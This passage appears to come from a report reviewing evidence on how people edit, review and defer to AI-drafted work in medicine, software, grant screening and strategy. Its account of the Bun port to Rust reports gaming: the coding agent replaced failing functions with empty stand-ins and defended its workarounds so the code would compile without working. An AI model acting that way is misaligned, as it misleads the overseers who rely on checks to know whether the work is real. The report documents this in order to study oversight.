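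## What editing catches, and what makes editors catch more

To edit an AI's draft properly, a person has to read it, check it against its sources, notice what it leaves out, make the changes and sign off the result. Some mistakes are much easier to find than others. If the employment report gives a figure as 16% in the text and 60% in the chart, the analyst can find the mistake by reading carefully. If the figure is wrongly given as 16% in both places, she has to check the programme's records. Neither step will reveal the missing comparison group, because the draft and the participants' records don't cover the applicants who didn't get a place. To find this error of framing, she has to think of an alternative to the agent's method.

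Most experiments on editing come from medicine, where editors can usually check a draft against a definite source, such as a scan or a recorded conversation.

### Radiologists who edit draft reports

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) had one board-certified radiologist and two trainees report on 20 chest CT scans. For half of the scans, each reader started from a standard template describing a normal chest, which is the usual practice, and for the other half from a simulated AI draft. The researchers planted one to three errors in half of the drafts, including invented findings and omissions of real ones. An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

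Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft, or 24%. Signed reports averaged 0.27 significant errors with drafts and 0.38 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Acosta and colleagues don't give the share of planted errors that survived, but their averages give a rough maximum. An average of 0.27 over 30 reports is about 8 errors, and roughly 15 of those reports began with at least one planted error. The readers must therefore have removed at least about half of the planted errors, unless many were too minor to count as significant.

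The experiment had only three readers, so it could have missed a sizeable loss of accuracy. Several of the researchers also work for a radiology AI company. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct. A reader could go straight to an invented nodule and check it, but if the draft had left out a real one, the reader saw only unhighlighted text describing a normal chest. The results don't separate invented findings from omitted ones.

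*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a larger study in routine practice, had two junior radiologists read each patient's images independently. One edited an AI draft and the other wrote a report unaided. The edited reports were better, averaging 4.36 for quality compared with 4.12 for the unaided ones. A preprint of the study, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), adds that at least three of the expert judges preferred the AI's own report to a radiologist's in 30% of comparisons, and preferred the AI-assisted report to the unassisted one in 52.7%. That suggests the junior radiologists improved the drafts, unlike the professional writers who edited ChatGPT-4's advertisements. But nobody planted errors in the drafts, so these scores don't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists left in.

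Estimates of the time saved vary widely. In a test of the CT model *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) by its developers, average reporting time fell from 26 minutes to 13 when readers could copy and edit the AI's report. But the radiologists said they had carefully reviewed each case themselves first. If they already knew the scan when they began editing, part of the saving came from that review.

Radiologists can miss many of an AI's errors, even with the image in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with the help of a supposed AI. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Neither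 figure comes from unaided readers, so the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Each suggestion was also a single category, not a draft. Still, even the most experienced readers misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

### Why small edits don't always save time

An editor can check a draft thoroughly and still change very little of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 patients and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work but reported no significant time savings. The researchers attribute the lack of savings to physicians' responsibility for every sentence, which means they have to verify even the text they keep.

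AI-drafted replies to patients show a similar problem on a larger scale. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York over 11 months and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, which appears to cover the same study, reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. If 20 of every 100 messages get a reply, clinicians save at most 400 seconds per 100 drafts, so they lose time overall if they spend more than an average of four seconds looking at each draft.

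Other trials of drafted replies have been no more conclusive. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Measured time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt less burdened.

Part of editing is adding what the draft left out. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI replies with what physicians had written in 146,000 portal conversations. According to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, the AI's drafts were often too long, included irrelevant details and skipped follow-up questions. A reply can contain no false statements and still give advice when it should first have asked how long the pain has lasted. The study measured the drafts' shortcomings but not how often a busy physician would notice them.

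### Do editors miss what is absent?

Omissions are the most common error in AI-drafted medical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Clinicians leave things out too. Fox and colleagues used AI models to check 98 clinician-written reference notes against consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, missing facts were the most common type. This standard is stricter than a clinic's, because a good note may leave out some of what was said.

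The evidence doesn't clearly show that people are worse at spotting facts missing from a note than errors in it. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical records, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, because the reviewer has to recognise something that isn't there. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors.

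AI reviewers catch added or altered statements more reliably than missing facts. Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and tested whether AI judges would score the flawed version lower. The judges did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%. An AI reviewer added to help a human editor therefore helps most with errors that are already visible.

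None of these experiments tested framing errors directly. A physician checking a note for omissions can compare it with the conversation, but the analyst has no list of the methods her agent could have used. Editors plausibly miss framing errors more often, but the farm experiment can't confirm this because both options were defensible. To settle the question, researchers would have to give professionals the same draft with either a wrong figure or an equally consequential wrong method, and count how many found each.

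### When drafts arrive faster than people can review them

Outside experiments, editors also have to decide which drafts to read closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product.

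Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. He and colleagues attribute a smaller rise, about 1.46 times, to AI use after allowing for trends that affected everyone. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Developers may have directed much of that work closely, so it isn't all AI-led, but somebody still had to review it.

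The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares don't show that people did more reviewing than before. The total number of pull requests had more than tripled, so the number with human comments rose by roughly two thirds even though their share fell. But the number without any human comment roughly quadrupled, and the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

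Reviewers paid less attention to all pull requests, not just those labelled as AI-authored. After adjusting for size, the labelled ones drew about 9% more comments than others by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found a general decline in review, in public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for the rest, some of which probably contained AI-written code that left no trace.

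### Why flat revert rates don't settle quality

He and colleagues looked for signs that worse code was getting through. The share of pull requests that developers merged was what they call "essentially flat", although they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. In the week or two after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality.

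The merge rate says little because the standard for merging had changed. A company that approves more work without comment can keep merging the same share even if the work gets worse. Reverts are more informative, but they depend on somebody discovering the mistake:

revert rate = share of changes with a serious mistake × share of those mistakes that someone finds and reverts

Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious mistake and colleagues find and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 2%. If mistakes rise to 6% and colleagues, who now read less of the code, find and revert only a third, the revert rate is still 2%. But the share of changes with an undiscovered mistake has doubled, from 2% to 4%.

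Even a constant rate of undiscovered mistakes would leave more of them in the product when the volume triples. Reverts also don't measure slower damage, such as code that works today but is hard to change next year. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes. Errors of framing are the least likely to appear in these figures, because a well-built feature that solves the wrong problem may never give anyone a reason to remove it.

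### Making editors give reasons

Unlike requiring editors to give reasons, combining pay with immediate feedback and letting the AI decide cases where its confidence is high both depend on known right answers.

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested one in a university data science course. Students spent 20 minutes writing a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed ones were a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical interpretation of possible results and a structure that didn't suit a proposal. Students also saw an on-screen note that AI can make mistakes.

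The students were randomly assigned to groups. In one, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. In another, 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Writing reasons reduced acceptance of all four flawed suggestions. The small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could be chance, so there is no sign that caution made students refuse good advice. A third group, of 62 students, could accept or reject the whole list with one click or choose to accept only some of it, and 32% accepted everything. Since 31% did so when they had to decide on each suggestion separately, the extra clicks alone seem to have had no effect.

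The main drawback was the extra time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time to decide rose from about 2 minutes to about 5, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. The average student accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion, so avoiding each one took roughly three minutes. But half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than the researchers would expect from current models. If only 10% were flawed and students behaved the same way, 100 written reasons would take an extra 37 minutes and prevent two or three bad changes, at about 15 minutes each. It is worth spending 15 minutes to avoid a bad choice of method when that choice decides a programme's future, but not to avoid a misplaced comma.

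The experiment can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending longer on the decision. Being asked for reasons may also have hinted to students that something was wrong, although students who had just become suspicious would probably have rejected more of the sound suggestions too. The researchers didn't check whether the revised proposals were better.

Many of the reasons were thin. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote comments such as "worth adding" or repeated the benefit stated in the suggestion, much as the farm analysts repeated their agent's arguments. Of those who rejected the suggestion with the made-up theory, only 14 questioned whether it was true. Another 18 objected only that it was irrelevant or contradicted their own hypothesis. Students who recognised the fabrication often knew the subject already, so requiring reasons may help most when the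 editor is well prepared. The requirement also covers only what the AI has proposed. The employment-office analyst could have written a sensible defence of every paragraph in the draft without thinking of a comparison group.

### Pointing editors to what is missing

Software can direct the editor's attention to possible gaps. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a system that compares a medical summary with its source and highlights source sentences that look important but don't appear in the summary. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without the system and 60.3% with it, and took no longer when using it. The second figure rises to 79.0% if it includes omissions that the system highlighted but the clinicians didn't identify, though it's uncertain how many of those they would have corrected.

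The amount of highlighting depends on the document. At the setting the researchers used for their main tests, the system marked about two sentences per chest X-ray report but 236 sentences, or 66% of the source, for long discharge summaries. An editor who has to read two thirds of the original is close to redoing the summary.

Fox and colleagues found that AI reviewers also improved when they had something specific to look for. The researchers had the model list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. The better of two versions still flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. The method also requires a transcript from which to make the list.

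### Answering first and seeing the alternative

To catch errors of framing, the editor needs a source of ideas other than the draft, such as her own judgement formed before she reads it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied "cognitive forcing functions", interfaces that deliberately interrupt quick acceptance. Tao and colleagues recount that people adopted the AI's advice more critically when it was delayed or when they had to ask for it. Later results are less encouraging. In the film experiments, having to ask for advice made people only slightly more willing to say they didn't know, and the farm analysts often switched to the agent's method after stating a different preference.

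Asking for a full answer first would also remove most of the reason for using a draft. In Acosta's experiment, writing a report from the template took 573 seconds and editing a draft took 435, so doing both would take longer than working without AI. A shorter answer is more practical. Before opening the report, the analyst could spend five minutes writing down which outcome she would measure and whom she would compare the participants with. How many more good suggestions she would then reject is harder to estimate. The fact-checkers already gave their own evidence about twice as much weight as the AI's prediction, and writing down a view first could lead them to give the prediction even less.

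The AI could instead present the strongest alternative to its own plan, which would take the editor only a minute or two to read. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose a version of this, in which the AI argues both sides. But the physicians in the sepsis experiment were drawn to whatever treatments the AI listed, and an editor who sees a persuasive alternative may likewise abandon a sound plan.

The AI also has to think of the right alternative. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions, and some lists lacked two valid entries. Two smaller models restored 10% and 15% of the missing entries. The largest restored 37.5%, but it proposed more than five unnecessary additions per list when nothing was missing. All three belong to the older Qwen2.5 family, and newer models may do better. An agent with the same weakness could suggest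 wages to the employment-office analyst as an alternative to employment, but still leave out the applicants who didn't get a place.

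## What happens when an AI proposes strategy to managers

Unlike a physician reviewing an AI-drafted note, a director reading an AI's proposal to close two training centres and open an online college has no source to check it against. Organisations make few decisions of this kind, and each takes years to produce results, which also depend on luck and competitors. Even then, nobody learns what the rejected strategy would have achieved.

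The small number of strategic decisions alone makes it almost impossible for an organisation to learn from its own record whether an AI improves its strategy. Suppose AI advice raised the share of successful decisions from 50% to 60%. An organisation would have to compare about 385 decisions made with the AI and 385 made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a conventional statistical test. At four decisions a year, that would take more than 190 years.

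The director will also have to explain her choice if the online college fails. That may make her check the AI's proposal more carefully, or it may make her more inclined to follow it because the recommendation gives her an excuse.

In a survey of 200 British business leaders by the market research company 3Gem, 62% said they used AI for most of their decisions. But this figure is self-reported, and most of the decisions a leader makes are not strategic.

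### Testing a strategy system called Aristotle

*Beyond Black Boxes*, an article in *Strategy Science*, describes Aristotle, a system of ten AI assistants that guides managers through strategic decisions. Some assistants help define the problem, some develop a "theory of value" (an explanation of how and why a venture would create value), and some help test the theory and estimate its chance of success. The researchers tested a much smaller version, in which one assistant proposed theories, another coached the user, and a third chose which of them answered each message.

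The experiment, run in December 2024, involved 976 American and British managers recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. They averaged four years of managerial experience. Each had to plan a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They first wrote a theory of value of at least 250 words without help, estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in it. They were then randomly assigned to revise it alone, with an ordinary GPT-4o chat, or with the small version of Aristotle. Both chats ran on GPT-4o and were called "Aristotle", so the managers' expectations should have been the same.

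Two experts in strategy and entrepreneurship scored all 1,952 versions without knowing which condition each came from. They considered each version's novelty, feasibility, environmental impact and financial impact, rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, and estimated its chance of success. The table shows how much more each measure changed with AI than when managers revised alone.

| Measure | GPT-4o chat | Aristotle |
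|---|---|---|
| Managers' estimate of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Experts' estimate of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Experts' quality score | +0.26 | −0.03 |

The ordinary chat improved the strategies modestly, and the experts' estimate of success rose by more than the managers' own. Aristotle made managers more optimistic without improving their strategies on average (both of the experts' figures for Aristotle are well within chance). The managers were already optimistic before anyone had AI help, giving their start-ups an average 63% chance of success. Those who revised alone raised their estimate by another 5 percentage points.

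The researchers deliberately made the test hard for Aristotle by using a stripped-down system, a fairly simple problem and participants they expected to be less reliable than senior executives, so the full system might do better. None of the companies was founded, so the scores measure only how convincing two experts found a short plan. Scores from two newer AI models broadly matched the experts' (a correlation of 0.74 before the revision) and also showed a small improvement with the ordinary chat. The result is therefore less likely to reflect just the two experts' tastes, but the models could have the same bias toward well-written plans.

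All the managers had also written their own strategy before they saw the AI's ideas, which gave them more protection than people usually have in AI-led work.

### Did experienced managers gain more?

Aristotle may have helped managers with at least ten years in management, a benefit its average effect doesn't show. Among these 184 people, it raised experts' quality scores by 0.42 points compared with revising alone (p = 0.046). If the estimates can be averaged in the usual way, the less experienced managers must have scored about 0.14 points lower with Aristotle than without it.

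The researchers conclude that systems should fit their users, and that Aristotle suited people with practical experience. The evidence for this is weak. The experienced group had only about 60 people per condition, and the researchers tested eight outcomes in several groups, so a few results near the 5% threshold were likely by chance. The ordinary chat also appeared to help experienced managers, by 0.20 points, and the two estimates are too imprecise to show that Aristotle helped them more.

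Experienced managers who used Aristotle gained 0.39 points in confidence on a seven-point scale compared with revising alone, more than the 0.23 points among all managers who used it. This contradicts the abstract of *Beyond Black Boxes*, which states that experienced managers improved "without confidence inflation". Their extra confidence may have been justified, since their strategies had improved. Their self-reported tendency to favour automated advice did not noticeably rise.

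The results differed for the 113 participants with doctorates. Those who used Aristotle raised their estimate of success by 8.4 points more than those who revised alone, but the experts saw no clear improvement in the participants' strategies. They may have used the system less critically. Of those with doctorates who used Aristotle, 64% sent only one message, compared with 34% of those who used the ordinary chat. They also tended more to hand over the whole task, whereas experienced managers more often asked Aristotle to evaluate or refine what they had written.

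These habits weren't randomly assigned, so the pattern can't show that asking for criticism produces better strategies than asking for a finished strategy. People who already have a good plan may find it easier to ask for criticism. The pattern still fits the drawing and story experiments, in which work tended to be better when people set the direction themselves.

### Screening proposals with and without the AI's reasons

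Managers also choose between strategies that others propose. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied the first stage of that choice at MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social ventures. They took 48 of the 531 proposals submitted to a competition on access to health care and asked 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 students which deserved a full review.

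A proposal had to meet five criteria. The three objective ones were that it had at least a working prototype, addressed the competition's question and depended on technology. The two subjective ones were that the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and that it was good enough to be worth an external reviewer's time. GPT-4 judged every proposal on each criterion. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI, the AI's verdicts alone, or the verdicts with written reasons. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal.

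The AI was strict. It recommended passing 42% of the proposals, whereas people without AI passed 68%. With the verdicts alone they passed 62%, and with reasons 57%. Counting only whether the screener's pass-or-fail decision matched the AI's, agreement varied with the type of recommendation:

| AI's recommendation | Agreement without seeing it | With verdict | With verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
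| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The first column shows background agreement. Seeing a recommendation to pass raised agreement by 10 percentage points, but the AI had more influence when it recommended a fail. On objective criteria, seeing the verdict raised agreement by 23 percentage points, and adding reasons made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, the verdict raised agreement by 20 points, and adding reasons raised it by about 12 more (p = 0.006).

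The AI's reasons therefore had their clearest effect where screeners could least easily check them. A screener can check the application if the AI claims that a venture has no prototype, but if it claims that the idea is too vague to deserve a reviewer's time, she can only compare that opinion with her own, and a fluent paragraph supporting it may persuade her.

Expertise did little to reduce deference to the AI. Experts followed recommendations to fail a proposal about as much as students did. The two groups differed only when the AI recommended a pass and gave written reasons, which made students about 16 percentage points more likely to pass the proposal than students without AI but made almost no difference to experts.

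The 24% in the table doesn't mean that the AI was wrong about the other 76%, because it may have noticed weaknesses that people excused. Screeners told Lane and colleagues that they often gave a proposal the benefit of the doubt, which MIT Solve can't do for every applicant. But the AI was also strict because its designers chose to fail any proposal that the model gave less than a 75% chance of meeting a criterion. They set that threshold, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary, because the organisers wanted to reject more than half of the proposals. Screeners who deferred to the AI were partly deferring to this threshold, though they hadn't seen anyone choose it.

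### Did the reasons improve judgement?

Lane and colleagues checked the screeners' decisions by having separate judges score the 48 proposals on four qualities. Good screening should produce a large gap in scores between proposals that pass and those that fail. The gaps below come from the researchers' regression.

| Quality | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
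| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of AI help were associated with better screening, but the experiment detected no further improvement from adding reasons. With reasons, the gaps were slightly smaller on three qualities and slightly larger on feasibility. Lane and colleagues write that verdicts alone produced the best selections, which slightly overstates the result, because the differences between the two AI conditions are small and inconsistent. On this evidence, the written reasons increased compliance on subjective criteria without improving judgement.

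The gains from AI help are also less certain than they look. The analysis covers 3,002 screening decisions, but they were all about the same 48 proposals, so a few unusual proposals could have affected the results considerably. Lane and colleagues don't report how well the AI's own selections scored, so it's unclear whether the screeners would have done better by copying them.

Popular accounts of the experiment tend to confuse compliance with quality. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* calls the version with reasons particularly effective, on the grounds that screeners followed it more. Boussioux is more careful in the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat*, where he describes a "human oversight paradox". Organisations give reviewers the AI's explanations to help them oversee it, but the explanations made reviewers more likely to go along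 with it. He adds that the AI did not speed up the work.

Lane and colleagues recommend training people in what they call AI interaction expertise, the ability to question an AI's output and use it well. They base this partly on mouse clicks. They report that when the AI gave reasons for failing a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it. Their regression doesn't quite show this. In every condition, screeners who clicked more were less likely to pass these proposals, and the AI's reasons only weakened that tendency. Training may still help, but the clicks are not good evidence that more engaged screeners were more likely to override the AI.

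Several screeners asked for the chance to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. That would take less time here than in most strategic work, because screeners judge proposals and don't have to write them.

### Advice to small businesses in Kenya

Otis and colleagues tested whether AI advice makes a business more successful, which judges' ratings can't show. In a five-month field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, they randomly gave some owners access to a GPT-4 assistant that offered business advice over WhatsApp, and gave the rest a standard business guide. They then compared the businesses' revenues and profits.

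On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on business performance. But owners whose businesses were doing well before the experiment performed about 15% better with it, while those whose businesses were doing badly performed about 8% worse. The advice may therefore have helped one group and harmed the other, which the average alone would not show.

An owner has to decide which suggestions suit her shop, which takes some of the same judgement that made the shop successful. If she cuts prices on the assistant's advice but there are no more customers to win, she earns less. This explanation would fit the gains among experienced managers in the Aristotle experiment. However, better businesses may also have had more money to carry out good advice, or been better able to recover from bad advice.

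Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to measuring what strategy is meant to achieve. But it tracked results for only five months, which favours advice that produces quick results. An owner who spent that time training an apprentice might have looked like a failure. Small traders also differ from corporate managers, who rarely see a single decision affect that month's takings and have to satisfy a superior as well as customers.

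### When managers penalise people for overruling the AI

Managers can make it sensible to defer to an AI, even for someone who knows better. In a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer (Frankfurt School of Finance and Management), Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam (both ESMT Berlin), decision-makers received an AI recommendation and could follow it or use their own judgement. Managers then set the decision-makers' bonuses. According to the researchers' press release on ResponseSource, managers paid less to people who departed from the recommendation, even when doing so led to a better outcome.

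The press release gives no figures for the size of the penalty or the number of participants. It also claims that the results show over-reliance on AI in many organisations, which a laboratory experiment can't establish. But the effect would matter even if it were fairly small, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose an employee earns a bonus *B* if a decision turns out well and loses an amount *L* whenever she overrules the AI. If the AI's option has a chance *p* of success and her own has a chance *q*, she gains by overruling it only when

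(*q* − *p*) × *B* > *L*

With a bonus of €1,000 and a penalty of €200, the manager gains from overriding the AI only if her option is more than 20 percentage points likelier to succeed. If the AI's strategy has a 50% chance and hers has 65%, the override would benefit her employer but lose her €50 on average. She therefore follows the AI, even though she has checked its work and has not overestimated it. Telling her to think more critically would not help, because she has already reached the right conclusion.

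The penalty for overriding an AI is likely to matter more in strategy than in a laboratory. Managers in the experiment penalized people for overriding the AI even though they could reward a good outcome soon after the decision. A director who rejects an AI's plan may have to wait years for a result that supports her, and if her own plan fails, anyone can point to the recommendation she rejected. If she accepts the AI's plan and it fails, nobody may ever find out how well hers would have done.

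Managers have some reason to be suspicious of overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examined bail decisions in which judges could overrule a predictive algorithm. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it in accuracy and fairness. Penalizing all overrides might therefore improve the average decision in such a court while discouraging the few judges whose overrides are valuable. A court with enough cases can identify those judges, but a company that makes four strategic decisions a year has too few to tell whose overrides are good, so it would have to judge each override by the reasons given for it.

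Social pressure can also make people defer too little. An employee who visibly relies on AI may get less credit for her work, or may worry that following its advice makes her look unskilled. She might then reject a good recommendation to prove that she is needed. Whether a company's employees defer too much or too little could depend on what its managers admire.

What a company calls its AI may affect how carefully managers check its work. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports an experiment in which some managers reviewed work attributed to an AI "employee" and others reviewed work attributed to an AI tool. For most managers, the label hardly mattered. But among the roughly 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, those who saw the "employee" label caught about 16% fewer errors. Wiles, one of the researchers, suggests that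 people regard a mistake made with a tool as their own, but can blame a named colleague for the colleague's mistake. Because this result comes from a subgroup, it needs to be replicated before companies change their organisation charts in response.

Companies could change the rewards instead. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that incentives are a cause of overreliance. In its experiments, dynamic incentives reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI, whereas fixed ones led people to pursue the reward at the expense of the task. A company that paid its managers €200 for every override, for example, would probably see them override many more strategies, including ones it should have kept.

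## What happened in projects that an AI ran

The managers in those experiments dealt with one plan or proposal at a time. An agent that runs a whole project makes a long series of decisions, and the people responsible see only some of them. Anthropic's R&D index measures how much work AI leads, but not how the projects turn out. Five documented cases from software, data analysis, research and commerce give some idea of the outcomes, which varied widely. The credibility of each account depends largely on whether someone could test the result without relying on the AI's description of it.

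### A software port with a million checks

Bun is a program for building and running JavaScript software. Jarred Sumner and his team had written most of it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. In May 2026, Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner reports that the work took 11 days (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026).

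Claude wrote the code, but the port was human-led because Sumner set the goal and most of the direction. He decided to translate everything at once and to keep the structure of the old code. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should look in Rust, then tried the resulting guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. Claude decided how to translate each file and how to fix what broke, with up to about 64 copies working at once.

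When something went wrong, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. Agents overwrote each other's work, so he banned the commands that caused it. When Claude was told to get the code to compile, it replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner had the reviewing agents reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he writes that the behaviour stopped within hours.

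Sumner could not have checked the port by reading all of it. It added about a million lines, which at one line per second would have taken 280 hours to read, more than the 264 hours in 11 days. Other copies of Claude reviewed each change under instructions to find what was wrong with it, but the main safeguard was Bun's existing test suite. The suite was written in a third language, so it could test both the old and new versions. On one Linux system, it made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running, which was sensible because the agents had already found a way to make code compile without making it work.

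Even so, the tests missed at least 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did). In one, a line that looked almost the same in both languages had no effect in the released Rust version, although it worked in the version developers use for debugging. Sumner says the team has fixed the 19 known regressions, and that the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he was reporting on his own project and his employer's model. An outside software developer, Willison (2026), has checked one of his claims, that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code now runs on the port. Willison searched his copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that the port is in use but doesn't show how well it works.

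The model use would have cost about \$165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner guesses that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work by hand, which makes the cost \$55,000 per engineer-year replaced, plus his own time. But he also says the team would never have spent that year. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing the bugs one at a time, so the port would not have happened without the model.

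### Analyses that only an expert could fault

Tests can show whether a translated program behaves like the original, but an analysis or a research paper has no original to match unless somebody has already done the work. In Caldwell's tests at Nesta, staff gave Claude tasks from analyses they had completed themselves and compared its results with their own.

The agents did extremely well on tasks with a clear definition of success. For example, every time they built a model to classify data, it beat Nesta's own benchmark on cases set aside for testing. They also succeeded every time at combining messy spreadsheets into one dataset.

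The results changed when the spreadsheets contained a break, where the organisation that produced the figures had changed how it defined and reported them. When Nesta told the agents to deal with such changes as appropriate, no run produced a comparable series. About 20% of runs succeeded when the instructions named the year of the change, and all succeeded when the instructions explained exactly how the definition had changed. The failed datasets looked clean, so an editor who didn't know about the break would have had no obvious reason to reject them.

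Another task was to redo an analysis that used difference-in-differences, one of the two comparison methods in the farm experiment. The agents' modelling choices changed the main estimate by up to 100%. Nesta's analysts had concluded that core assumptions behind the method were violated. The agents did not reach that conclusion in any run, even when their model and estimates were nearly identical to the analysts'. In some runs they raised concerns, but in most they described the evidence as reassuring or inconclusive. The employment-office analyst would have received a similar report, with one or two caveats and an estimate that looked usable.

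Caldwell doesn't say how many runs there were, which matters because the agents recognised the violation in none of them. If they had a 20% chance of recognising it in each run, they would miss it in all of five independent runs about a third of the time, but almost never in all of fifty. Nesta's own analysts also served as the standard, and a second team might have judged the assumptions differently. Nesta has no AI model to sell and has given its staff Claude Code, so it has no obvious commercial reason to make the agents look good or bad, but its analysts were assessing a tool that could take over part of their work. They first ran the tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no change with the newer Fable 5.

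### Research papers that their own reviewer kept rejecting

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom than Nesta did. They had agents try to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was whether a language model's personality can be divided into traits that people can measure and adjust separately. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a certain kind of model for tabular data is becoming less accurate.

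The human researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, chose the hypotheses, data and experiments, and decided when to give up on an idea. Each had \$3,000 of model use, separate computing time and five days, later extended to six. Apart from granting the extension, people intervened only to fix a software fault and to ask for clearer writing.

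The agents handled the engineering, including debugging rented processors and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the original authors reviewed the finished papers and gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1, both clear rejections.

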